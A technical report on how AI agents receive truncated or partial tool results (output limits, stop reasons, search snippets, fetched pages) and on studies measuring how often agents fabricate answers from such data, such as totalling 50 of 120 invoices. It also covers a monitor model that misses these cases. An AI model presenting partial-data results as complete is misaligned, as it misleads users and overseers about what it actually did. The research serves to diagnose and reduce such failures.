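| Claude Code, whole file | A number of tokens | The first page and a notice |
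| Claude Code, successful command | About 30,000 characters | A short preview from the start and the path of a file |
| Claude Code, failed command | About 10,000 characters | The beginning and the end |
| Claude Code, file names | 100 files | 100 names and a truncation flag |
| Terminal agent, file | 2,000 lines by default | Further lines on request |
| Terminal agent, search | 50 matches and 30,000 characters | Advice to narrow the search |
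| Terminal agent, command | 30,000 characters | The first and last 10,000 characters |

The terminal agent's rule for commands leaves an output of 30,000 characters whole but cuts one of 31,000 to 20,000, so a slightly longer output can give the agent much less text.

Claude Code gives the model less output from a failed command than from a successful one. When a command fails, Claude Code reads up to 30,000 characters of its output by default, then cuts that to a 10,000-character excerpt. If a failing test run prints 200,000 characters, the model receives about 5% of them, and the result doesn't include the path to a file with the rest. Claude Code also treats some commands as failures when nothing went wrong. For instance, `pgrep`, which searches for running programs, returns exit code 1 when it finds no match.

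In Claude Code, Grep can count the matches in each file and add a total at the end. Before version 2.1.208, if a display limit shortened the list of files, the total covered only the files still listed and could be wrong. The total now covers all the files. The old behavior is the same mistake as the invoice error, except that the tool did the faulty addition and gave the agent the result.

Limits change often, so older complaints may no longer apply. In 2025, users of the coding tool Cursor reported in the forum thread *Read >250 lines in agent mode* that agents received only the first 250 lines of a file even when they requested all of it. Notices that results are incomplete also change. According to Anthropic's Claude Code changelog (2026), since November 4, when Claude searches the directory of connectors to outside services in a cloud session, the results have included a notice that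 the search covers only part of the directory.

### Responses that stop early

A model's own response can also stop before it is finished, which creates a partial tool result when one agent works for another. Suppose the main agent asks a subagent to check all 120 invoices and list the findings, but the subagent reaches its output limit after invoice 70. The main agent then receives a well-written list that can look complete but contains findings for only the first 70 invoices.

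Model providers report why a response ended in a separate field. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* gives the values for Claude:

| Stop reason | Why the response ended |
|---|---|
| `end_turn` | The model finished |
| `max_tokens` | It reached the output limit set for the request |
| `model_context_window_exceeded` | It filled the context window |
| `tool_use` | It is waiting for the harness to run a tool |
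| `pause_turn` | It reached a limit on tool calls that run on Anthropic's servers |

All of these arrive in successful responses, so a harness that checks only for errors will miss the truncation. If the harness copies the subagent's text to the main agent without the stop reason, the main agent receives the 70 findings with no sign that they are incomplete. Anthropic advises developers to always check the stop reason and to add a notice to truncated text.

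A pause is easier to mishandle, because the model continues only if the harness sends the response back. By default, the pause comes after ten rounds of server tools such as web search. Anthropic's sample code repeats the request up to five times and returns the last response, which contains only the final part of the model's turn. A developer who wants the whole turn also has to keep the earlier parts.

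Most agents receive responses as a stream, in small pieces as the model writes them. The stop reason is empty until near the end. If the connection drops before then, the harness has some text but no stop reason. In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, Joshi (2026) tested this on Crewroom, a desktop harness he built, and found that it stored and displayed the interrupted response as complete. He proposes that a harness either withdraw such a response or keep it, mark it as partial and ask the model to continue.

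### Tool calls cut off while writing

To create a file, a model writes a tool call that contains the file's full text. A long file can therefore use up the output limit before the model finishes the call. If the model is writing a report on 120 invoices, the call might end in the middle of the entry for invoice 83.

Anthropic advises checking whether a response that reached the limit ends in an unfinished tool call and, if so, repeating the request with a higher limit. It is dangerous for the harness to run the half-written call instead, and Joshi lists this among the faults a harness should test for. The incomplete text is usually not valid JSON, but a harness that tries to repair it could add the missing quotation mark and bracket and save the incomplete file.

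The mistake is then hard to trace. An agent that opens the report the next day sees no truncation notice, because the tool returns the whole file, but the file covers only 82 invoices and part of another.

An agent can also read part of a file and then overwrite all of it. Claude Code's Write tool replaces the whole file with the text the model provides, so a model that had seen only 50 invoices could delete the other 70. To prevent this, Claude Code requires more than a read with a "PARTIAL view" notice before the model can overwrite a file.

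### Timeouts and subagents

A command that runs out of time may leave correct but incomplete output. Suppose a script prints the invoice total for each month and times out after April. The printed totals are right, but the output looks the same as it would if May and June had no sales.

Claude Code allows each command two minutes by default and up to ten if the model requests it. When the time is up, it usually moves the command to the background and lets it continue. The result includes the sentence "Command did not complete within its 120s timeout and was moved to the background" and the path of the file collecting the output. Claude Code stops some commands instead, including any that run Git.

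On Linux, a user can limit how much memory Claude Code's commands may use. If the commands exceed that limit, the operating system kills one of them, and its result doesn't show that the memory limit was the cause.

Subagents have their own limits. The documentation for Strands Agents, a framework for building agents, lists separate stop reasons for the cap on a single model response and for the limits on an agent's turns and total tokens. The remedy depends on which limit the agent reached. A response that reached its cap needs a continuation, but an agent that ran out of turns may have written a complete message that covers only part of the work.

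In Claude Code, the main agent sees only a subagent's final text, not its tool calls or their results. If the subagent reaches its turn limit, the harness marks the text as partial, and the main agent can tell the subagent to resume. In Sehgal and colleagues' harness, 51% of the 554 workers stopped at exactly their limit, so their reports could have been incomplete even if every tool result they read was complete.

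### Runs that end before the work is done

Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) measured how often whole runs end early in *K-Bench*. They took 178 requests that scientists had sent to a commercial research agent and gave each one to nine models in the same harness. Three language models then judged the 1,602 runs. A run counted as a success if at least two of them judged that the scientist would need no follow-up.

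| How the run ended | Runs | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| Normally | 1,354 | 47.4% |
| At a context window limit | 224 | 0% |
| With an error | 14 | 0% |
| During a tool call | 10 | 0% |

About one run in seven ended early, and none of those succeeded. The cutoff may not be the only cause of these failures, because difficult tasks tend to produce long runs. In a slightly different count, the researchers classified 258 transcripts as truncated. These averaged 2.18 out of 10, compared with 6.73 for the others.

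A larger context window did not reliably prevent truncation. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Muse Spark 1.2 both had windows of about a million tokens, but truncation affected none of Gemini's runs and 52.8% of Muse Spark's. Muse Spark filled its window faster because it often repeated unproductive tool calls and 26% of its calls returned errors.

When a judge marked a run as truncated, the judge also recorded missing output files 65% of the time. Brueckner and colleagues recommend that harnesses save intermediate files during a run, so that a cutoff doesn't destroy the work already done.

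## Search snippets and partly fetched web pages

The limits described so far cut a result by its length or by the position of its text. A search tool also leaves out text based on the agent's query. *Equal Accuracy, Unequal Evidence* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026) notes that search is often the tool an agent uses most, and that traditional search services return addresses, titles and snippets. To read the rest of a page, an agent has to open it with a second tool, which may also lose some of the text.

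### How a search tool picks a snippet

Most search tools pick text that shares words or meaning with the query. Du, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A-RAG*, describe a simple version for an agent that searches a document collection. The software first splits the documents into chunks of about 1,000 tokens. For a set of keywords *K*, the snippet from a chunk *c* contains every sentence with at least one of the keywords:

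*Snippet*(*c*, *K*) = {*s* ∈ *Sent*(*c*) : some *k* ∈ *K* appears in *s*}

Here *Sent*(*c*) is the set of sentences in the chunk. A second tool in the same system compares meaning instead. It turns the query and each sentence into a vector, a list of numbers that represents meaning, and returns the sentences whose vectors are closest to the query's. Both tools omit the sentences around a match unless those sentences match too.

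Suppose a user asks whether their ten-year-old can swim free at the local pool this Saturday. The pool's page includes these lines:

```
These prices are for summer 2025.
The café opens at 9 a.m.
Children under 12 swim free.
This does not apply at weekends.
```

The agent searches for "children" and "swim free", and the tool returns one line:

```
... Children under 12 swim free. ...
```

The snippet accurately quotes a whole sentence and seems to answer the question. But the offer excludes weekends, and the date at the top of the page suggests it may have expired. Adding "Saturday" to the search keywords would not help, because the page uses the word "weekends".

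Truncation would have produced a less convincing result. If a tool had kept only the first two lines, the agent would have had the date and the café's opening time but nothing about children, so it would have had a reason to read on. A snippet keeps the text that looks most like an answer, and can easily lose qualifications because they often refer back with a word like "this" and repeat none of the keywords. The dots around the snippet show that text is missing, but they appear around almost every snippet, so the agent can't tell from them that this gap matters.

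Some tools also shorten the passage they pick. In *Search, Inspect, Fetch*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a tool that finds the passage sharing the most words with the query and keeps its first 25 words. Its snippets can therefore omit a condition that appears in a neighboring passage or after the 25th word of the chosen one.

### Unread text and unlisted documents

Opening the pool's page would correct the answer in this example. It would not help if the pool had announced a Saturday closure on a separate page that the search didn't list. To find that page, the agent would need a different query or a longer list of results.

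*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) includes tests that help to separate the two problems. The researchers gave agents 830 difficult questions and a fixed collection of 100,195 web documents averaging about 5,200 words each. Each search returned only the first 512 tokens of each of five documents, so the agents saw truncated text rather than snippets. The researchers then gave two models an extra tool that returns a whole document. In a separate test, they skipped the search and supplied every document that human annotators had marked as evidence for the question.

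| Model | Correct with previews only | Correct with a full-document reader | Full reads per question | Correct with all evidence supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 35.42% | 43.61% | 1.85 | 93.49% |
| Qwen3-32B | 10.36% | 11.69% | 0.27 | 83.25% |

The reader raised GPT-4.1's accuracy by about 8 points. Qwen3-32B used it only about once every four questions and gained little. For 86.5% of the questions, the first 512 tokens of at least one relevant document contained the answer. A model may still need the rest of that document, or other documents, to recognize the answer.

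GPT-4.1 gained another 50 points when it received all the evidence. Documents its searches missed therefore seem to have lowered its score much more than unread text in the documents it found. The comparison probably overstates the difference, because the supplied set contained no irrelevant documents that could have lowered the score.

Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026), in *Rethinking Agentic Search with PI-SERINI*, tested newer models on the same questions. Their search tool retrieves up to 1,000 documents, displays extracts from the first five and stores the rest of the list for the agent to browse. All the models could open documents, so the results don't show how much a reader adds for newer models. With GPT-5.5, the agent answered 83.1% of the questions correctly, and the logs show how far the evidence documents got:

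| Stage | Share of evidence documents |
|---|---|
| The search retrieved the document | 94.7% |
| The agent received an extract from it | 73.6% |
| The agent opened or cited it | 58.9% |

The search missed only about 5% of the evidence, but another 21% was in parts of the stored lists that the agent never browsed. A log that records only what the search retrieved would show those documents as found, although the model received none of their text. Longer lists did little to fix this. In a test with GPT-5.4, raising the number of documents per search from 5 to 1,000 increased the share of evidence retrieved from 70.5% to 95.8%, but the share that reached the model as extracts never rose above 74.7%.

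GPT-5.5's high accuracy also shows that an agent often doesn't need all the evidence. Hsu and colleagues note that agents can often put together an answer from the extracts without opening a document.

The most common failure also depends on the collection being searched. Wang and colleagues sorted the errors of a 30-billion-parameter search model by cause. On a version of BrowseComp-Plus, the search failed to list any of the key pages for 42.7–46.5% of the questions. On two sets of questions about Wikipedia articles, the more common failure was that the agent opened a relevant page but still answered wrongly (48.2–60.1% of the questions). Better snippets or longer result lists would do little to prevent those wrong answers.

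### Why agents still need snippets

Returning the full text of every search result avoids misleading snippets but can make answers worse. Wang and colleagues compared an agent that received full pages with every search to one that saw short previews and chose which pages to open. On BrowseComp-Plus, the agent that received full pages answered 13.6% of questions correctly and used about 142,000 tokens per question, while the agent that chose its pages answered 34.7% correctly and used 68,000. On HotpotQA, an easier set of questions about Wikipedia articles, the difference in accuracy was only 1.3 percentage points.

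The researchers' own system lets the agent open a single section of a page. Each search result includes a title, the page's section headings and the 25-word snippet. When they removed only the snippet, accuracy fell by 2.9 to 6.8 points across three question sets. The agent made more model calls without the snippets, but this didn't make up for the loss. A heading such as "Prices" gives the topic of a section, while a snippet gives the agent some evidence of whether the section deals with children.

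*SEEDS* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar benefit from letting the agent choose. Its agent receives previews of about 60 tokens for ten documents and can open any of them, whatever their rank. The table gives QwQ-32B's averages over six question sets.

| What the agent reads after each search | Exactly correct answers | Documents read per question |
|---|---|---|
| The top 3 documents | 37.5% | 7.7 |
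| The top 10 documents | 35.3% | 14.9 |
| Documents it chose from previews | 41.6% | 3.1 |

The gain in accuracy may be smaller for stronger models. Liu and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on four question sets, comparing an agent that used previews with one that read every result. Accuracy with previews ranged from 1.4 points lower to 1.2 points higher, but the agent using them opened 44–61% fewer documents or pages.

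Snippets also matter less when the full text is short. In one test, Du and colleagues replaced their snippets with the complete chunks and removed the tool for reading them. Accuracy, as judged by a language model, changed by less than one point on each of five question sets. Including a 1,000-token chunk uses far fewer tokens than including a web page of several thousand words.

### Answering from snippets alone

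Choosing well from snippets helps only if the agent then reads the full passages behind them. In *Before Reasoning Can Fail*, Roh and Han (2026) measured what happens when it doesn't. In their setup, a search returns five short snippets, and a second tool returns the full passage behind any of them. They used 1,000 questions from each of three question sets in which the answer usually depends on facts from several passages.

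GPT-5 mini, at its lowest reasoning setting, often searched and then answered without reading any passage. Roh and Han reran the questions with a harness rule that rejected an answer until the agent had read at least one passage. The table covers the questions the agent originally answered without reading.

| Question set | Questions | Correct without reading | Gain from forced reading |
|---|---|---|---|
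| HotpotQA | 215 | 58.1% | 14.9 points |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 261 | 42.1% | 19.9 points |
| MuSiQue | 617 | 22.5% | 14.9 points |

The rule raised accuracy by 3.2 to 9.4 points across all questions, including those where the agent had already read something. The agent answered some questions correctly without reading, but it didn't reliably distinguish these from the ones where it needed to read.

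The extra text explains only part of the gain. When Roh and Han put the same passages into the prompt without a read call, accuracy recovered by less than half as much. More reasoning doesn't reliably fix the problem. At GPT-5 mini's medium reasoning setting, errors linked to too little reading became less common on two of the question sets. But in a separate test with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger budget for hidden reasoning did not necessarily lead the model to read more.

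The full set of 12,000 runs, which also included GPT-4o mini, produced 3,807 wrong answers. By one automatic count, 46.5% of these showed only signs of too little reading, while 21.4% showed no such signs and came after the agent had read a relevant passage. The 21.4% figure is probably too low, because MuSiQue lacked some of the labels needed to identify relevant passages. All the models tested are small or older, so these rates may not apply to current ones.

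Designers can also tell the agent not to rely on snippets. The tool description in A-RAG states that snippets "are NOT sufficient for answering questions" and instructs the agent to read the full chunk before answering. Du and colleagues did not test whether this instruction changes what agents do. The instruction is too strict as a general rule, since a snippet with a phone number may be all the user needs, but following it would prevent the mistake about the pool.

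Snippets are an even weaker basis for choosing a page when it has to meet several conditions. In *Needle in the Web*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025) gave six search systems 663 queries, each with three vague details that a single web page had to mention. Many pages matched one detail, and agents often chose a page from fragments without checking the rest. One system, Search-R1, returned only the parts of a page that overlapped with the search snippet. It sometimes retrieved the correct page but left it out of its final answer because the other details were in parts the model never received. No system found more than 33.2% of the pages, though the models date from 2025 or earlier.

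### How fetching a page loses text

An agent that opens a web page may not receive all of it. The fetching tool downloads the page, converts it to plain text or Markdown, and often applies a size limit, as file-reading tools do. The tool can lose text at each step.

Web pages are written in HTML, which mixes the article with menus, styling and scripts that the converter has to remove. If it removes too much, a table can disappear, and the agent can't tell that the page ever had one. If it removes too little, the clutter takes up space needed for the article. In one test, Cascade, the agent in the Windsurf code editor, retrieved 220 to 240 kilobytes for a page that the tester expected to be about 85. The extra text included styling code and three copies of the menus, for desktop, mobile and the sidebar.

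Cascade first returns a numbered list of the pieces of this text, and the agent then requests the ones it wants. Agents differ widely in how many they request. On this page, Claude Opus 4.6 requested all 54 pieces and still didn't get the whole text, because the tool left out the middle of 51 of them, about 132 kilobytes in total. Each of the 51 included a notice giving the number of missing bytes. For another page, the list had no descriptions, so an agent could not tell which pieces contained the article and which contained only styling code.

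Other text isn't in the download. Many sites send a nearly empty page and use a script to load the content in the browser. A tool that downloads the HTML without running scripts gets only the nearly empty page, perhaps with a title and a menu. The pool's page might arrive with the heading "Prices" and nothing under it. Running a real browser solves this if the tool waits long enough for the content to load, but it is slower.

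Fetching a page can fail even with a browser. Two of the three open-source agents in the *Needle in the Web* tests downloaded pages with basic software libraries, and the third used an automated browser. Wang and colleagues found that all three frequently received empty responses or error messages instead of the full contents, even from major sites such as CNN. They don't report how many of these failures came from scripts.

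Some tools pass the fetched page and a question to a second model and give the agent only that model's answer. This keeps a long page out of the agent's context window, but the question determines what the answer includes, as it does with a search snippet. If the agent asks "Do children swim free?", the second model might reply "Yes, under 12" and leave out an exception for weekends. The agent can't tell from this reply whether the page had no exceptions or the second model omitted them.

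A fetch can also return the wrong page. In another Cascade test, the tool changed the address of an Anthropic documentation page before requesting it, and none of the five models tested received the page. On a third attempt, Claude Opus 4.6 got a "not found" page of 35 to 40 kilobytes, so the size of the result did not reveal that the content was missing.

A page's author can also influence what falls outside the visible part, so missing text isn't always missing by accident.

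### False reports of truncation

Agents sometimes report that a page is incomplete even though the tool has returned the whole source. In one Cascade test, the source was a Markdown documentation file with one HTML table. The tool returned the file as written, but in all five runs the agent took the mixed format as a sign that conversion had failed or retrieval was incomplete.

The file also lacked a list of allowed values for one of its fields. Agents concluded that the conversion had removed the list, but the file never contained it, so fetching the file again would not have helped. The website apparently adds the values when it displays the page.

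One of the models, SWE-1.6, had received about 4.8 kilobytes, which its report described as 24% of the expected 20. The expected size came from the prompt, and the tester thinks it was probably an earlier measurement of the same page with a different tool that kept the menus and styling. The model treated 20 kilobytes as the size of the file, although it could have used its search tool to check.

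Agents can also disagree about the same page. Five models used Cascade to fetch one web page, and their reports ranged from no truncation to truncation notices in four places. The notices were in pieces 13, 17, 18 and 25, so an agent that opened only pieces 0, 20 and 32 saw none of them. Its report was accurate for the pieces it had read but not for the whole page. These tests involved only a few runs on each page, so they show that such errors happen but not how common they are.

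## What agents do with partial data that looks complete

An agent can also make the opposite mistake and accept a partial result as complete. Three studies from 2026 measured what agents do when a tool fails or returns bad data. All three found that agents handle error messages much better than calls that only appear to succeed. But the studies' results seem to conflict on how dangerous truncation is and whether reasoning helps.

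### How often agents fabricate an answer

Kaynar and colleagues wrote 30 tasks that agents complete with real files, databases, shell commands and a small local web server. In each test run, the software broke one tool call in one of nine ways, such as a timeout, a denied permission or a partial result. Every task had another way to reach the right answer, so an agent could still succeed by switching tools or finding the data elsewhere.

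Four agents produced 2,100 of these runs. A judge model, Claude Opus 5.5, compared each final answer with the known correct one. It counted an answer as an honest failure if the agent reported that the data was unavailable or gave no result, and as a fabrication if the agent stated a wrong or unsupported value as fact. By this definition, an agent that adds up 50 of 120 invoices and presents the sum as the total has fabricated an answer, even if it didn't intend to deceive.

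| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial result | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Malformed output | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Locked database | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| All nine faults | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% |

Every agent fabricated more with partial results than with any other fault. The revenue error described at the start of this report ($32,000 instead of $48,750) came from one of the runs with partial results. When a permission was denied, agents were much less likely to answer correctly, but they usually said they had failed.

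The 38.3% figure probably understates the danger of partial data. It covers 324 runs, but in 17 of them the agent never made the call the software was set to break, and in another 84 the fault changed nothing, for instance because the result had only one row. That leaves 223 runs with altered data. If all 124 fabrications came from those runs, the rate would be 56%. However, some of the altered data wasn't partial, because the software changed the numbers in the web server's replies instead of removing any.

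DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 5.5% of all its runs, Llama 3.1 70B in 18.7%, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 19.0% and Llama 3.1 8B in 25.9%. When results were partial, even DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 27.2% of its runs. Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the type of fault matters more than the model, because it explains 6.1% of the variance in fabrication, compared with 3.8% for the model. Both shares are small, so neither helps much in predicting a single run.

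### Why half the data can be worse than none

The faults in the main test differed in several ways, including which tool they affected and whether a retry could succeed. Kaynar and colleagues therefore ran another test in which they broke the same call each time and varied only what it returned.

| What the tool returned | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
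| A valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| A message that the data was unavailable | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

Agents fabricated less and answered correctly more often when their request for data was denied than when they received partial data. The share of honest failures hardly changed. This is probably because agents looked for another source after a denial, but used the partial data when they had it. The size of the effect varied by model. DeepSeek-V4's fabrication rate fell from 25% with partial data to 0% with a denial, while Llama 3.1 8B's fell only from 37% to 33%.

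Kaynar and colleagues call this behavior "silent ingestion" because the agent accepts the faulty data the first time it appears and bases its answer on it. In 554 of 609 runs with partial or malformed data, the agent repeated the faulty call at most once, and 27.8% of those 554 runs ended in fabrication. The logs don't support the other explanation the team considered, that agents fabricate after several failed attempts, when they are running out of steps.

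Agents that repeated a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for those that did so at most once. This difference doesn't show that retrying prevents fabrication, because the second group includes all the runs with partial results, which never visibly fail. When the tool denied access, agents fabricated in 11–15% of runs however often they retried. In this test, repeating a call that returned partial data would have returned partial data again.

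### Error messages and plausible values

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, measured an earlier step, whether the agent treats a bad result as a problem at all. Six models worked on 24 tasks in simulated services, including a file system, a trading account and a travel booking service. Three of the four faults tested produced an error message. With the fourth, the call succeeded but returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number changed by 20–60% or a list with an item missing. Such a list is an unmarked partial result, but Kraishan gives no separate figure for those cases.

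A judge model read each tool call, its result and what the agent wrote next, without knowing whether there had been a fault.

| Tool result | Agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|
| Explicit error | 91.3% |
| Plausible wrong value | 58.8% |
| Correct result, no fault | 26.8% |

Agents reported a problem in about a quarter of trials where the call had worked (last row), so some of the reports counted in the second row's 58.8% may have been about something other than the wrong value. The judge also made mistakes; its labels matched a human's in 85.9% of the 92 trials that both had coded.

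A test of whether the agent completed its task could miss these errors. When the agent received a plausible wrong value, the simulated service ended in the same state as in a normal run 60.4% of the time, only slightly less often than two normal runs of the same task matched each other (63.3%). Kraishan points out that a wrong value affects what the agent reports, not what it does to the service. An agent asked to total the invoices and then archive the file could archive it correctly and still give the user the wrong total.

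### When the answer is visibly missing

Sethi and colleagues tested 1,024 questions about fictional company systems, each asking for one exact value, such as an account balance. The tool always returned something unusable, and calling it again gave the same result, so the only right response was to report the failure. The main analysis covers 688 questions and one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The researchers counted a response as dishonest if the model gave a value the result couldn't support, or if it declined for a false reason, such as claiming it had no access to account balances. The table shows the rates under a "deployment" prompt, which instructed the model to base its answer on the value the tool returned.

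| Failure | What the tool returned | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|---|
| Redacted | "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | 45.3% |
| Corrupted | Unreadable characters in place of the value | 23.3% |
| Stale | Outdated information or an unavailable value | 18.6% |
| Wrong structure | A response without the necessary field | 14.0% |
| Empty | No data | 8.1% |
| Truncated | Text that stops before the value | 3.5% |
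| Server error | An error status | 0.0% |
| Timeout | An error status | 0.0% |

Each row covers 86 questions, so 3.5% is only three responses. The rate for truncation ranged from 4.7% to 10.5% under the three other prompts in the same comparison.

The judge found only one response among 5,111 in which a model gave a value with a warning. This is a problem when a partial result supports a weaker answer, such as "at least $21,000", although the results in this benchmark rarely supported any answer.

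### Why truncation was dangerous in one study and mild in another

Kaynar and colleagues found that truncated data was the worst fault in their study, while Sethi and colleagues found that it was the mildest of the six failures without an error status. The most likely explanation is that the data remaining after truncation differed between the two studies.

Suppose an agent receives the first 50 of 120 invoices. If the user asks for the amount of invoice 90, the agent can see that the row is missing. The truncation in Sethi and colleagues' test was similar because it always removed the requested value. If the user asks for the total, the agent can add up the 50 rows and get a result that looks like an answer, as happened in the revenue example.

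Both studies contain evidence for this explanation. When Kaynar and colleagues replaced partial data with an empty result in the same tasks, fabrication fell from 35.2% to about 20%. In Sethi and colleagues' results, the two highest rates came from failures that left some text where the value should have been. Among failures without an error status, truncated and empty results had the two lowest rates.

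The second piece of evidence is weaker than it looks. Few users would mistake "[REDACTED]" for an account balance, yet it had the highest fabrication rate. Sethi and colleagues count a response as a fabrication even if the model only repeats the unusable text, as in "The current balance is #Zx!!". Such an answer is bad but less likely to mislead than a believable total. The order at the bottom of the table also depends on the prompt. With the standing instructions from smolagents, an agent framework, truncation had a higher rate (10.5%) than empty results (5.8%) or responses with the wrong structure (4.7%).

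The studies also differ in ways unrelated to the cut. They used different models, and an agent in Kaynar and colleagues' test could still find the right answer by another route. A direct test would keep the model, tool and file the same and ask one question about a missing row and another about the total. None of these studies ran such a test. The explanation fits the evidence well, but the size of the effect is unknown.

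A low fabrication rate on truncated lookups is therefore weak evidence that an agent will get totals and counts right. An agent could easily pass Sethi and colleagues' test and still calculate a total from half a file.

### Why agents accept partial data

An agent is usually right to trust a tool, and doubting every result would waste a lot of work, so the agent needs some reason to doubt a particular one.

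In Kraishan's tests, agents noticed all three types of explicit error at almost the same rate (91.2% to 91.6%), even though the errors called for different responses. Kraishan concludes that agents react to the error message rather than to the content of the result. To notice a wrong value without an error message, an agent has to compare it with something else, such as a longer version of the same list from earlier in the conversation.

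*Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) had already found this trust in tools in five models given arithmetic problems along with a broken calculator's output. The models often copied the wrong output and made up a justification for it, and some did far worse than without a calculator. Yet when asked only whether to accept or reject the output, GPT-4 chose correctly 92% of the time. The models could often recognize a wrong result but didn't reliably check for one while solving the problem.

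Arithmetic is an easy case because the model can work out the answer itself. An agent usually has no independent idea of what a company's invoices should add up to, so $21,000 looks as reasonable as $48,000.

Language models may also struggle to detect missing text even when they have the full version for comparison. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about 10% of its lines or numbers removed, and asked what was missing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 69.6 out of 100 on a measure that penalizes both overlooking omissions and reporting false ones. It scored 96.0 on number sequences but only 40.0 on code changes.

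Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates each piece of text to the others. A removed line leaves no text for attention to act on. When they put a placeholder where each line had been, scores rose by 35.7% on average. That fits their explanation, but a placeholder would also help by marking where text is missing. These models are old, and the scores may not hold for current ones.

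An agent that receives a list of 50 invoices with no truncation marker has no original to compare it with, so it could not detect the 70 missing invoices however carefully it read the list.

The agent's instructions can add to the problem. Sethi and colleagues examined the standing instructions in nine agent frameworks and found that none specified what to do when a tool returns an error or an unusable result. Many agents are therefore told to answer without being told how to report that they can't.

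Accepting a partial result can also lead to more errors later. Singh and colleagues note that an agent can keep reasoning from a partial result, unlike an explicit error. It might use the $21,000 total to calculate an average, then a forecast, and each step would make the original gap in the data harder to find.

### Does reasoning help?

Kaynar and colleagues reran their tasks without the reasoning that the agents normally write before each action. Fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6% across all faults and from 38% to 52% on partial results. The researchers think writing out its reasoning gives the agent a chance to notice that a result looks incomplete before using it.

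Kraishan's results seem to point the other way. The six models formed three pairs, each with a reasoning model and a standard model from the same family. The reasoning models treated a faulty result as a problem 9.3 percentage points less often on average. They were also 10.4 points more likely to change their next action after a fault.

The two studies compared different amounts of reasoning. Kaynar and colleagues compared some written reasoning with none. Kraishan compared standard models, which could already write between tool calls, with reasoning models that had an extra thinking phase of up to 2,048 tokens. A little reasoning could prevent many mistakes even if more of it adds nothing.

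The two studies also measured different things. Kaynar and colleagues graded the final answer, while Kraishan's judge looked for signs of a problem in what the agent wrote after the faulty result. The judge would therefore miss a model that noticed the fault and changed its plan without mentioning it. This could explain why the reasoning models appeared to notice faults less often but changed course more often, though the data aren't enough to confirm it.

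Three of Kraishan's four faults also came with an error message, so the average is weak evidence about partial data in particular. The difference was 16.6 points for the Qwen family, 6.2 for Claude and 4.0 for DeepSeek, and only Qwen's held up in all the statistical checks.

The studies agree that reasoning did not lead to more success. Kaynar and colleagues' agents gave correct answers in 45.5% of runs without written reasoning and 45.6% with it. When they reasoned, they fabricated fewer answers and admitted failure more often. In Kraishan's pairs, the reasoning models recovered from faults about as often as the standard ones.

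The evidence supports letting an agent write some reasoning before it acts on a result, but not choosing a reasoning model because you expect it to catch partial data.

### Instructions to be careful

All these groups tried to make models more careful by changing their instructions, with very different results.

| Added instruction | What the researchers measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
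| The calculator may be wrong, so check it | Correct answers by GPT-3.5 | 46% | 81% |
| State whether retrieval worked | Dishonest responses | 14.10% | 0.87% |
| Check whether each result is as expected | Plausible wrong values noticed | 60.6% | 59.6% |
| Report unavailable data and don't fabricate | Fabrication on partial results | 38% | 40% |

Sun and colleagues tested the calculator warning on models that were writing out their reasoning. The warning helped weaker models most, while GPT-4's accuracy rose only from 86% to 89%.

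Sethi and colleagues' instruction required the model to begin its answer with the line `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED`. Of the 688 responses, 92 improved and one got worse. Two other instructions told the model to verify the result but didn't give it a failure status to report. They left the rate at 4.51% and 6.54%. The researchers conclude that the model needs an explicit alternative to answering. Adding the line to the instructions of three agent frameworks also helped. With CrewAI's instructions, for example, dishonest responses fell from 28.29% to 6.09%.

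A program can read the status line, which was usually reliable. When the model wrote "FAILED", the rest of the response was honest more than 99% of the time. When the model left the line out, it fabricated in almost half the cases. But every result in the benchmark was unusable, so a model that always wrote "FAILED" would have scored very well. The benchmark therefore doesn't measure how often the instruction would make an agent reject good data.

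It also doesn't show that the line would help with the invoice total. The instruction lists errors, empty results, redactions, unreadable text and data of the wrong shape as failures. The 50 invoices fit none of these categories, so an agent that thinks it has the whole file would probably write "OK".

Kaynar and colleagues' honesty instruction has the same limitation. It reduced fabrication from 15% to 6% when a tool denied permission, but did not reduce it when a tool returned partial results. They write that such an instruction doesn't help an agent that "has not noticed its data is incomplete".

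Kraishan's instruction to check each result had no clear effect on either Claude model tested. Kraishan suggests that Sun and colleagues' warning worked better because their models judged a single output, while Kraishan's agents had to notice the problem during a longer task. The models in the calculator test could also check the answer by doing the sum themselves.

### A second model as a monitor

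Kaynar and colleagues also added a monitor, a second, stronger model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) that watches the agent and can send it corrections. Once an error has appeared, the monitor reviews every step. Before the agent gives its final answer, a program checks whether the main values appear in the tool results and recalculates any sum, average or count from the rows the agent retrieved. If the answer passes, the monitor checks whether it addresses the user's question. The agent can revise a failed answer once.

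Across all faults, the monitor raised the share of correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and cut fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8%. On partial results, fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. A version that used only the program's checks on the final answer did not reduce fabrication on partial results, where the rate was 40.7%.

The difference arises because the monitor starts reviewing steps only after an error, and a partial result doesn't produce one. In 224 of the 324 runs with this fault, the monitor never acted. The recalculation doesn't help either, because it uses the same incomplete rows. If the agent received 50 invoices and answered $21,000, the program would add up the same 50 invoices and confirm the answer.

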